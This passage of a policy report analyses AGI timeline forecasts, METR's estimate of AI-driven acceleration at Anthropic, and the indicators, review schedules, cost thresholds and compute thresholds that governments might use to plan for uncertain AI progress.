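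The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold at a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but described it as plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

### From "twice as fast" to 1.7

The AI Futures Project needed to know how much of the faster pace was due to AI, and METR's numbers can be combined in more than one way to estimate this. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the extra speed, AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. If AI and the other causes multiply each other's effects, the figure is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Starting from the benchmark estimate of 1.9 instead of 2, the same two methods give 1.72 and 1.67. Lifland and colleagues put AI's effect at 1.7.

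METR's uncertainty also applies to this figure. If Anthropic's pace were 1.3 times the old one and AI's share were still 80%, AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2. At three times the old pace, it would be about 2.4. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so Greenblatt would have been right if the true figure were at the bottom of METR's range.

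A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the case in which AI doubles the overall pace:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If AI speeds up only the software part, software has to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the estimates are uncertain.
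2. Better software requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra compute, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes even more labour. Cotra's guess is about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is consistent with the tenfold figure. However, people have overestimated such gains before, and the tenfold figure depends on a very simple model of research.

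### What the group did about its failed forecast

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues themselves reported that their most aggressive model had given such a speed-up a probability of under 4%. They warned that they had worked quickly and might have made errors.

The group left the model unchanged but kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later, because simulations that match both figures tend to have slower growth.

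Filtering is a legitimate way to apply Bayes' rule if the model is basically right. It is less convincing here because the evidence was so improbable under the model that the surviving simulations are unusual in other ways too. In the median surviving simulation, AI was already as good by September 2026 as a typical human researcher at choosing which experiments to run. The group therefore also tried several simpler methods.

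| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

These methods support a date in 2027 or 2028 without relying on the unusual simulations. But they rely heavily on Anthropic's data, so several of the dates could be wrong for the same reason if the company's progress is unusual or its staff exaggerate.

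The group also looked for the cause of the failure, considering both wrong parameters and wrong structure, but reached no strong conclusion. An obvious possible cause is the December change, which moved the group's dates later by years, largely by assuming smaller research speed-ups before full automation of coding. METR's estimate suggests that those early speed-ups are large.

The group also gives AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. This forecast and the one for a superhuman AI researcher assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a government that thinks a slowdown is possible has to lower them. If the chance without a slowdown is 60%, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule out 2027, the overall chance is 48%. The group is campaigning for such a slowdown, which gives it a reason to sound urgent, but it moved its dates later throughout 2025 even though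 that made its case less urgent.

### Who moved less

Several prominent forecasters revised their views in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano, who argued in 2018 for a slow takeoff, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz himself made only minor changes, because Anthropic and OpenAI had described a similar pace for months. He thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some people are overreacting.

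Sceptics mostly accept that Anthropic has sped up but dispute the cause. In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Nobody credited AI coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

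This explanation fits METR's view that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It does not explain why METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but METR's reasons are redacted. In 2027, Anthropic's score should keep rising at about 29 points a year if the benefit was a one-off, or faster if AI is speeding up its own development.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that another pattern also fits well: a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A jump alone does not fit the unreleased models in METR's data. Part of the apparent doubling could therefore come from a single, larger family of models, which would make the underlying acceleration smaller but not remove it.

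A third objection is about computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of Greenblatt's in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers far more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute for testing ideas. If labour and compute both grow fourfold, progress becomes four times as fast, whereas labour alone would have made it only 2.1 times as fast. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. If it were 45%, AI's contribution to a doubled pace would be a factor of about 1.4 rather than 1.7. The conclusion depends on how much research compute Anthropic added, which Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives.

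Naam doubts that the benchmarks are much of a guide to real research. By his figures, the original *AI 2027* forecast of 80% time horizons is more than 110 times what OpenAI and Google see in their own work. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, so Naam and METR could both be right. But the AI Futures Project's forecast requires AI to take over the messy parts of research as well.

Some of the disagreement predates METR's assessment. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR reduced the AI Futures model to eight parameters and got a date of about 2032 for 99% automation of AI research. The result shows how much the date can depend on how a modeller simplifies the same basic idea, although Kwa's milestone differs from a superhuman AI researcher.

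### Steady direction, unsteady dates

Throughout these revisions, the group expected AI to keep improving and AGI to be possible within a few years. Even after METR's 2025 trial of programmers, it still expected AI to automate first coding, then AI research, and so speed up its own development.

That consistency doesn't prove the mechanism is right. Before November 2026 the group had little direct evidence that AI was speeding up AI progress as a whole, and the strongest evidence it has now is the part Anthropic redacted. The objections from nostalgebraist and Tadepalli concern this point. The direction of capabilities is much more certain, since even these critics agree that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before.

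The medians were too unstable to plan around. Suppose an agency needed three years to train its model testers and wanted them ready by the end of 2030, Kokotajlo's January 2026 median for AGI. It would have planned to start hiring at the end of 2027. By November, the group gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before that hiring began. Kokotajlo's January forecast had already included about a 10% chance of AGI by some point in 2027, so an agency that looked at the whole distribution would have had a reason to start sooner.

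## Choosing indicators and review dates in advance

If the median forecast shifts too much to plan around, an agency can still decide now which observations would change its mind and when it will check them. Forecasters call these observations indicators. To choose them, the agency starts with a crux, a question whose answer would change a forecaster's conclusion. It asks people on each side what they expect to see by a given date, then keeps only the observations on which their predictions differ.

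Dropping the predictions on which both sides agree can leave very few. In July 2025 CSET hosted a workshop that included Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who expects much slower change. The participants spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and found none. Members of both camps then jointly wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, which lists what they agree on.

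### Three cruxes

Sarma and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about AGI to three questions. One is whether developers can reach AGI by giving current methods more computing power and data, or will need fundamentally new methods. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so higher scores won't show which side is right. The informative evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, and from whether the resulting models can handle tasks unlike those in their training data.

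Another crux is how quickly AI will spread through the economy. This is hard to settle gradually because today's figures fit both views. If AI use grows but productivity barely moves, AI may be slow to make a difference, or firms may be in the early years of a reorganisation that raises productivity later, as happened with electricity.

The takeoff crux is how fast capabilities will grow once AI does much of AI research. An indicator for takeoff has to track both the share of that research AI does and the pace of progress. The share is the most direct evidence, but it can rise without progress speeding up. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI may have to do more of the work just to keep progress at its old pace.

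If capabilities grew quickly inside AI companies but spread slowly outside them, a government watching the economy would see little sign of this until a company decided to release something.

### The case for slow change

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 Knight Institute paper by Kapoor and Princeton's Arvind Narayanan, makes the best-known case for slow change. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and expect it to transform society, but over decades.

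They think most of the barriers are outside the lab. Agents are unreliable, much professional knowledge is unwritten, firms have to connect AI to their existing systems, and some regulations forbid its use. A better model does little to remove these barriers.

In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan used software engineering as a test case. Writing and debugging code was about a third of the job, and the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did the coding instantly and the other work stayed the same, the job would take two-thirds as long, a speed-up of only 1.5 times.

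On this view, AI will do more and more of the coding and the routine parts of research over the next few years, while companies keep most of their staff and the economy changes gradually. In September, Narayanan wrote that AI was already writing nearly all the code for many software teams. These teams released software somewhat faster but still needed engineers. Narayanan likewise expects no sudden change when AI can do nearly all the tasks in AI research, because people will still do the work that is hard to specify as a task.

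### The case for rapid acceleration

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the opposing view into three claims: that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, which will greatly speed up progress; that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human; and that those systems will transform the world soon after they arrive. Each claim combines a direction with a speed, so someone can accept the direction and reject the speed. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to doing this, since they think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks.

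AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to them directly and begins by disputing the claim that AI will spread slowly. Sarma and colleagues summarise the usual argument, which is that AI as capable as the best people could learn how a workplace operates and solve its own deployment problems, so the history of electricity would be a poor guide to how fast it spreads.

Some of the people building AI also expect rapid change. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Their letter implied that the companies were close to fully automating that research. IFP, a policy institute, examined the letter's argument and found empirical support for rapid progress toward full automation. The AI Futures Project also forecast rapid progress, with a superhuman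 AI researcher in 2027.

### Where the two sides agree

According to Asterisk, both sides think AI could outscore human experts on nearly all of 2025's benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They agree that AI will spread gradually until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade.

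They also wrote that their thesis is "more likely" to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In July Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" something like that causes a break with the past.

Predictions that both sides share can still show that both are wrong, and two of them have already run into trouble. In November 2025 everyone who signed the statement thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but *AI 2027* has since moved its dates much earlier. They also all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but it has already made such discoveries in mathematics.

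### Five sample indicators

METR's time horizon is a poor test between these two views. Both expect AI to master benchmark tasks soon, so a high score would barely favor either one.

The share of AI research that AI does looks more promising as an indicator, but it has a similar problem. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported Anthropic's figure in September. Narayanan thinks this kind of measure could approach 100% without any sudden change, so a rise to 60% would not be evidence against his view. The agency should use the share to decide when to closely examine the pace of progress, on which the two sides do differ.

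The table gives five indicators that separate the theses better. The ranges are illustrative, and neither side has endorsed them. A real agency should ask each side to fill in its own column before new results arrive.

| Indicator | Source | Latest value | End of 2027 if AI is "normal" | End of 2027 if AI accelerates | Reading that prompts a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary software projects** (scaling crux) | The agency's twenty unpublished month-long projects | No result yet. In November 2026 none of six models met Epoch AI's standard on its own work | 0–7 accepted | 12–20 accepted | 10 or more |
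| **Reliability of agents** (scaling crux) | Narayanan's team | Up 5–10 points in about two years | Up another 4–8 points | Up 15 points or more | Up 10 points |
| **Open-ended research** (takeoff crux) | Narayanan's team | Agents lack creativity and judgement | Worse than human work on most problems | At least as good on most problems | At least as good on a quarter |
| **Pace of Anthropic's models** (takeoff crux) | METR, using Anthropic's capability index | About 29 points a year | 15–35 points a year | 45 or more | Above 40 or below 20 |
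| **Work tasks done with AI's help** (diffusion crux) | LEAP | 5.7% at the end of 2025 | 8–15% | 12–30% | Above 15% |

The test on ordinary projects follows a suggestion in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* to pick tasks that people do at work and regularly check how well AI does them. The test is less rigorous because people have to judge the results, but it covers work that benchmarks miss.

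Reliability differs from average accuracy. Of two agents with 70% accuracy, one might complete the same 70% of tasks every time, while the other might have a 30% chance of failing on each attempt at any task. If each agent tries every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 70% of tasks, and the second on only 17% (0.7⁵). A firm can safely give the first agent the tasks it always completes, but it has to check everything the second one does. Narayanan's team also measures whether agents cope with small changes, know when they have failed, and avoid irreversible mistakes. The "normal" range in the table is based on agents continuing to improve at their past rate for 18 months.

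For the research indicator, the team gives agents a machine-learning problem that human researchers have solved in unpublished work. Those researchers then judge the agents' work. Narayanan concedes that agents could overcome their current weaknesses soon, so a good result would be weaker evidence against slow change than the table suggests.

The pace of Anthropic's models separates the two sides more clearly. Suppose a pace above 40 points a year has a 60% chance if AI is accelerating and a 10% chance if it isn't. Seeing that pace would raise an undecided forecaster's probability of acceleration from 50% to 86%, and not seeing it would lower that probability to 31%. The lower limit of 20 matters too, because a return toward the old rate of 15 would suggest that the recent speed-up was temporary.

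The diffusion indicator is the weakest of the five. Its two ranges overlap because both sides expect AI to spread gradually for now. It is still worth watching because it is relevant to the agency's forecast about jobs.

### Updating RAND's table

RAND included a similar table in its review, with a column for the current state of AI. Much of that column was out of date within months.

| Area | RAND's description, early 2026 | Late 2026 |
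|---|---|---|
| Novel reasoning | Well below experts on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles | The best score on FrontierMath reached 94% by September |
| Automation of AI research | AI makes researchers more productive, but humans direct the research | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development |
| Economic effects | Some workers are more productive, but national statistics show no effect | Still no large effect on GDP or employment |
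| Training costs | The largest runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Anthropic has begun reporting how it allocates its computing power |
| Security-related abilities | Broad knowledge, but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | Agents can finish week-long software tasks, so this description no longer fits |

One entry was doubtful from the start, because another chapter of the same review reports that a Google model had scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-2 by February. The agency should put a date beside every value in its own table and name someone to update it.

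### Triggers and tripwires

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set concrete triggers for reassessing their assumptions, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or substantially automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks designed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people dispute their significance when they arrive, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

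Both pieces of advice make sense if a trigger commits the agency to a review but leaves the response open. The agency could promise that, within 30 days of an indicator crossing its threshold, a named official will publish a decision on whether to change the forecast and the policies that depend on it. The official could decide to change nothing, but would have to give reasons. A milestone would then be less likely to pass unnoticed, as some earlier ones probably did, and the agency would not be forced into a policy that no longer fits.

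Automatic responses are easier to justify inside AI companies, because a company controls both the tests and the safeguards and can act quickly. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes "tripwire capabilities", abilities so dangerous that a company would need strong and possibly costly protections once its AI had them. A delay in adding those protections could be catastrophic. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published relatively detailed frameworks along these lines by December 2024.

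People can still disagree about a numerical threshold, as METR did with Anthropic over the company's early-warning line. RAND's software trigger is also disputable, because AI does much better on projects whose results are easy to check than on ordinary ones. The agency should therefore set the threshold for a review so that it is crossed well before delay becomes dangerous.

More indicators also produce more false alarms. If each of five independent indicators has a 10% chance of crossing its line by luck in a given quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), but the chance of two or more is only about 8%. A sensible compromise is for staff to check any single crossing within days, and the official to hold the full review if they confirm the reading or a second indicator crosses its line.

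### How often to review

Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments would be too slow if AI could transform society by the late 2020s. A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold between annual reviews. Tests can also quickly become useless. CORE-Bench tests whether AI can reproduce the results of published research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later. An annual review might have recorded only one useful score in between.

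Monthly reviews would mostly pick up noise. On the same 3.6-month trend, the time horizon grows by a factor of 1.2 in a month, which is less than the typical scatter of a factor of 1.4 assumed in the earlier worked example. In three months it grows by a factor of 1.8, which is easier to detect. Telling this trend from a seven-month one takes longer, since the two differ by a factor of only 1.3 after three months and 1.75 after six. The agency could therefore record its indicators every quarter and decide every six months whether to change the underlying thesis. Employment figures need only an annual review.

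Fixed review dates help forecasters update in both directions, because they then look at the evidence in quiet months as well as eventful ones. AI Futures Project publishes quarterly updates, one of them subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor complained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that disappointment with GPT-5 had won them new supporters. They argued that if one product can change someone's view of AI's whole trajectory, the evidence behind that view can't have been very reliable. A product launch should prompt an early review only if it moves an indicator past its threshold.

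Each review should also check whether the indicators still work. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, it could say only that the model's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. An agency with no backup measure would have had to wait for METR to write harder tasks.

### When companies hold the best data

Public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, as Anthropic acknowledges. The best evidence is in company records of things like how much code agents write and how many experiments they run. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three public measures: how much of the work of AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic published its current figures and said it planned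 to give outside evaluators access similar to what its own risk teams have.

This is useful, but the company still chooses the definitions and can stop publishing. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers at AI companies have reasons to emphasise how much AI contributes, while the companies may fear that high figures will attract regulators or help competitors. Because the bias could run either way, the agency can't correct for it by raising or lowering every number. It should pay more attention to changes in a measure than to its level, provided the definition stays the same.

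The agency could also agree on a yes-or-no question with an outside evaluator who has access to the data, such as "Has Anthropic's capability index risen faster than 40 points a year over the past six months?" A one-word answer reveals little to competitors, so a company has less reason to block it than it had to redact detailed evidence from METR's assessment. The agency would still have to trust the evaluator. Sarma and colleagues recommend that companies record such data in standard formats now, so they can share it securely if governments later require it.

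The agency should decide beforehand what it would conclude if a company stopped reporting. If the company is three times as likely to stop when AI is speeding up its research as when it isn't, its silence should raise the agency's probability of a speedup from 50% to 75%. If the company is equally likely to stop in either case, the agency learns nothing from the silence and has to rely on released models, which show how fast the company was progressing some months earlier.

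## Matching policies to what the forecast supports

A review can change an agency's forecast without changing any of its decisions. Suppose preparing for a dangerous AI ability costs 1 unit of money and would prevent a loss of 10. Preparation pays if

probability of the danger × 10 > 1

which means any probability above 10%. If new evidence raises the probability from 15% to 30%, the agency should already have been preparing and should carry on. A rise from 5% to 15% is smaller in percentage points, but it does change the decision.

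The break-even probability is the cost of preparation divided by the loss it would prevent. If preparation costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 10, the break-even point is 10%, and a rise in the forecast from 15% to 30% doesn't change the decision to prepare. If preparation has only a 50% chance of working, it prevents a loss of 5 on average and the break-even point moves to 20%. The same rise then changes the decision because it crosses that point. An agency should therefore work out its break-even point before it pays for a better forecast. If every forecaster it trusts gives a probability well above that point, it gains little by finding out which of them is right.

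### Adding a two-year lead time

If the preparation takes two years, an agency that starts in December 2026 is protected from the end of 2028, and a danger that arrives sooner does its full damage. Two forecasts that both give a 30% chance of the danger by the end of 2031 can therefore lead to opposite decisions if they differ on how much of that chance falls before the end of 2028.

| Forecast | Chance by end of 2028 | Chance in 2029–2031 | Average loss prevented by starting now | Worth a cost of 1? |
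|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early danger | 25% | 5% | 0.5 | No |
| Late danger | 5% | 25% | 2.5 | Yes |

An earlier danger can therefore weaken the case for slow preparation, but it strengthens the case for a faster measure. For example, a cruder measure that costs 2 and is ready almost at once would prevent an average loss of 3 under either forecast.

Officials may prefer to wait a year, until December 2027, for better evidence, but this would leave the agency exposed throughout 2029. If the danger has a 4% chance of arriving in 2029, the expected loss from waiting is 0.4. If there is also an even chance that the new evidence will show preparation to be unnecessary, the expected saving is 0.5, so waiting is slightly better. If the chance of arrival in 2029 is instead 8%, the expected loss is 0.8 and the agency should start now. The agency therefore needs the probability for that particular year,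 which it can't get from a median date or a statement of direction.

Governments also misjudge how long their own policies will take to prepare. In May 2023 the European Commission asked for technical standards for "high-risk" AI, a category that includes systems used in hiring and medical devices. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026, 41 months after the request instead of the planned 23. The delay was one reason EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. An agency that expects to need two years should check whether its plan would still make sense if the work took three and a half.

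### Which policies need a date

Sarma and colleagues divide policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Some are worth adopting whether it comes in 2030, in 2050 or through methods that nobody uses today. For governments, these include building technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track trends, and forums for international coordination. Because these are skills and institutions, they keep their value if the technology changes.

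Other policies make sense only on certain timelines, such as strict near-term safety requirements if powerful AI is close, or a wait-and-see approach to jobs if it is further away. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state their timeline assumptions openly and revisit them as evidence arrives.

A directional forecast is enough to justify the robust policies. For example, the agency's model testers would be useful even if AI agents took until 2035 to handle month-long projects. Timing still affects how the agency hires. If it expects such agents in 2028, it should borrow specialists until its recruits finish training.

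RAND's review also matches each area of policy to the evidence that should prompt action.

| Area | What should prompt action | Reason | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstrated capability | A model that can help design a pathogen is a concern once it exists, even if nobody sells it | Access to models before release, and people who can test them |
| Research, infrastructure and training | Nothing in particular, since support continues throughout | Programmes take years to mature, and stopping and restarting them is costly | Steady funding |
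| Help for workers | Observed changes in jobs, wages and productivity | Officials can measure these and adjust their response | Money for unemployment insurance, retraining places, and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs |

Forecasts of AI's effects on society have a mixed record, which supports the rule for workers. A government that spends on retraining when job losses appear is less likely to waste money than one that spends because of a forecast. The rule for research is less convincing. Steady funding may be right for the whole budget, but timing still matters when officials choose between projects, because a project that needs ten years to produce anything is worth less if transformative AI arrives in three.

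### When the warning is too short

The rule for security fails if preparation takes longer than the warning period. Suppose an agency needs 24 months to prepare, and criminals can use a dangerous capability six months after a company first demonstrates it. The agency has to start 18 months before the demonstration, based on a forecast. Sarma and colleagues accept part of this point, since they advise security officials to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.

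One solution is to act on an earlier milestone, but the right milestone depends on the pace of progress. Suppose the danger begins when AI has a 50% time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of work. To get two years of warning, the agency has to start when the horizon reaches

160 / 2^(24/D) hours

where D is the doubling time in months. With a seven-month doubling time, that is about 15 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it is only 1.6 hours. If the horizon was already 40 hours in November 2026, as in the earlier example, both points have passed. An agency that needs two years is already late on either trend, and should begin at once with whatever it can finish soonest.

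Sarma and colleagues similarly advise starting now and favouring quick measures, because many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time if the shortest credible timelines are right.

Help for workers has the same weakness. If AI took over many kinds of office work within a year or two, new jobs might not appear fast enough for retraining to help. New benefit systems also take years to legislate and set up, so a government that waits for job losses before starting on one will leave people unprotected when they most need help.

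A legislature can reduce this problem by building a system before using it. It could set up a new unemployment benefit now but start payments only when job losses in the affected occupations pass a stated level. The government would pay the modest cost of the system based on a forecast, and the much larger cost of the benefits only after seeing the losses. RAND's warning against automatic responses applies less to job losses than to AI milestones, because governments already measure employment and can stop the payments if the losses reverse.

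### The argument from unequal costs

Many people argue that governments should plan for early AGI because being unprepared would be much worse than preparing too soon. If powerful AI arrived in the early 2030s and governments had done nothing, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards and regulators would have to improvise. If it arrived in 2050, a government that had prepared in the 2020s would still have its testers, monitoring systems and technical staff.

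Sarma and colleagues also set out the case against giving short timelines too much weight. Money spent on a speculative danger cannot be spent on present problems. Premature rules can hold back open-source developers, make it harder to use AI for defence, and favour large companies that can afford to comply. These harms attract less attention than a disaster would because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

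Unmeasured damage can change whether a policy is worth adopting. Suppose a safety rule costs 1 to administer, does another 2 of damage that nobody measures, and would prevent a loss of 10. An official who counts only the administrative cost will adopt the rule whenever the probability of that loss is above 10%, but the true break-even point is 30%. At 15%, the official would adopt a rule that does more harm than good on average.

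The argument can also justify almost any precaution if the possible loss is large enough. If preparation costs 1 and the loss is 1,000, the break-even probability is 0.1%, and forecasters have no track record that would let anyone distinguish a 0.1% danger from a 0.01% one. But it is also a mistake to dismiss a catastrophe because its probability is hard to measure. Forecasters do not need to make such fine distinctions when credible estimates are all in the tens of percent, as several of the AGI forecasts for the next few years are.

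Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early can entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The EU's high-risk rules are arguably an example of acting too early. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the rules are too demanding, and that the 2026 postponement delayed them without fixing them.

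The argument from unequal costs is therefore strongest for measures that a government can redirect or reverse. If AI progress stalls, the agency can move its testers to other work. A badly designed rule is harder to undo, because companies will have spent money complying with it and it will protect some of them from competitors.

### Spreading effort or placing a bet

In an essay on broad timelines for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues for planning across the whole range of plausible dates for transformative AI. Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. Officials who hear such a range may pick whichever date suits them. Ord compares them to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Officials may also wait for the uncertainty to clear, but by then it will probably be too late for anything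 except crude measures.

Ord thinks governments should do more to hedge against transformative AI arriving early, but that people who already work on AI safety may be neglecting slow projects. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. Ord gives transformative AI a 1-in-5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. Some slow projects also grow. Giving What We Can, a charity Ord co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate more, now has over 10,000 members.

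The size of this discount depends on the forecast. Someone who gives a 60% chance of transformative AI within five years should expect the book to keep only 40% of its value. The book could still be the best choice if, before the discount, it would do three times as much good as the next-best project, provided that project would be finished in time either way.

Long timelines also affect the content of a plan. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one change of president, other companies may lead AI development, and China may make its own advanced chips. Ord therefore puts less value on plans that depend on today's politics or the goodwill of current leaders.

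Critics reply that people can do more good by preparing for short timelines. They argue that fewer people are doing so, the danger is probably greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles the present one. Work aimed at early AI may also remain useful if AI arrives late, whereas a ten-year project would not be finished in time if AI arrives in two years.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its authors describe as rough, distinguishes the probability of a scenario from leverage, or how much good an effort would do if that scenario came true. This dispute often mixes up the two. Someone deciding where to work should multiply them.

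The note compares three timelines, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, partly because a slower transition would leave less room for a few people to seize power. At the upper estimate, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point on the 2035 timeline would need to reduce it by more than 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline to have more leverage there. If they also thought 2035 twice as likely as 2027, they would need to reduce the risk on the 2027 timeline by more than 3 points.

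The best choice also depends on what someone has to offer. According to the note, experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably have the most leverage on short timelines, when skilled people will be scarce. Funders may do better on medium timelines, because new organisations need time to put large sums to good use. Other efforts to improve the long-run future, such as preventing coups that use AI, probably have the most leverage if AI is more than ten years away. These conclusions rest on guesses, but a government can also use the distinction by assigning its current experts to the early case and funding training for the later one.

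In *Powerless Predictions*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues against hedging by individual organisations. Leicht's reason is that AI policy mostly advances through brief windows of opportunity, such as the first major misuse of AI or the first job losses that the public notices. An organisation can use such a window only if it has proposals and allies ready and people believe it already cared about the issue. For example, an organisation that expects job losses to come first should spend years working with unions. One that tries to prepare for everything will have middling credibility on every subject.

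The organisations Leicht describes need to forecast whether job losses or catastrophic misuse will come first, but they can begin building alliances without knowing the year in which either will happen. Leicht admits that an organisation that bets wrongly may become nearly obsolete, and relies on other organisations to have made different bets.

That will work only if the bets differ. Suppose four organisations each prepare for one of four equally likely trajectories. If they coordinate so that each prepares for a different trajectory, one of them will be ready whatever happens. If they choose independently at random, the chance that at least one is ready is 68% (1 − 0.75⁴). If they all follow the same influential forecast, the chance falls to 25%. The last case is a real risk because forecasters in this field read the same reports and often make the same mistakes.

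Leicht's advice suits advocacy groups better than governments. A country can survive the failure of one campaign group, but it usually has only one agency responsible for testing AI models, so that agency has to be useful on every plausible trajectory.

### A forecast written into law: compute thresholds

Several laws depend on a forecast about computing power. Lawmakers wanted to regulate the most capable AI models without burdening everyone else, so they set thresholds for the number of arithmetic operations that developers use in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶.

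*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, notes that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides companies into two groups. Lawmakers have to compromise between what they care about, such as danger, and what they can measure.

The thresholds were based on the assumptions that more training compute meant more capable models and that only a few companies would reach the chosen level. Training compute has kept growing, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates the rate at about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 20 months, enough to cover the gap between the EU's threshold and Biden's. A threshold set at the size of the largest runs in late 2023 would be about one sixty-fourth the size of the largest runs three years later.

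The other assumption has weakened. Bengio and colleagues report that AI's gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as letting models use more computing power when they answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that would normally need 10²⁶ training operations but might need only 10²⁴ if the model could try a problem many times or reason for longer. Such a model would be well below the EU's threshold, which counts the computing power used for fine-tuning and for producing synthetic training data, but not for answering people's questions.

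These two changes call for opposite revisions. A law meant to cover only the leading models needs a threshold that rises about fourfold a year. If the law is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold has to fall as developers learn to get the same abilities from less training. The forecast that compute would keep growing was correct, but lawmakers can't use it to choose which way to move the threshold until they decide which models the law should cover.

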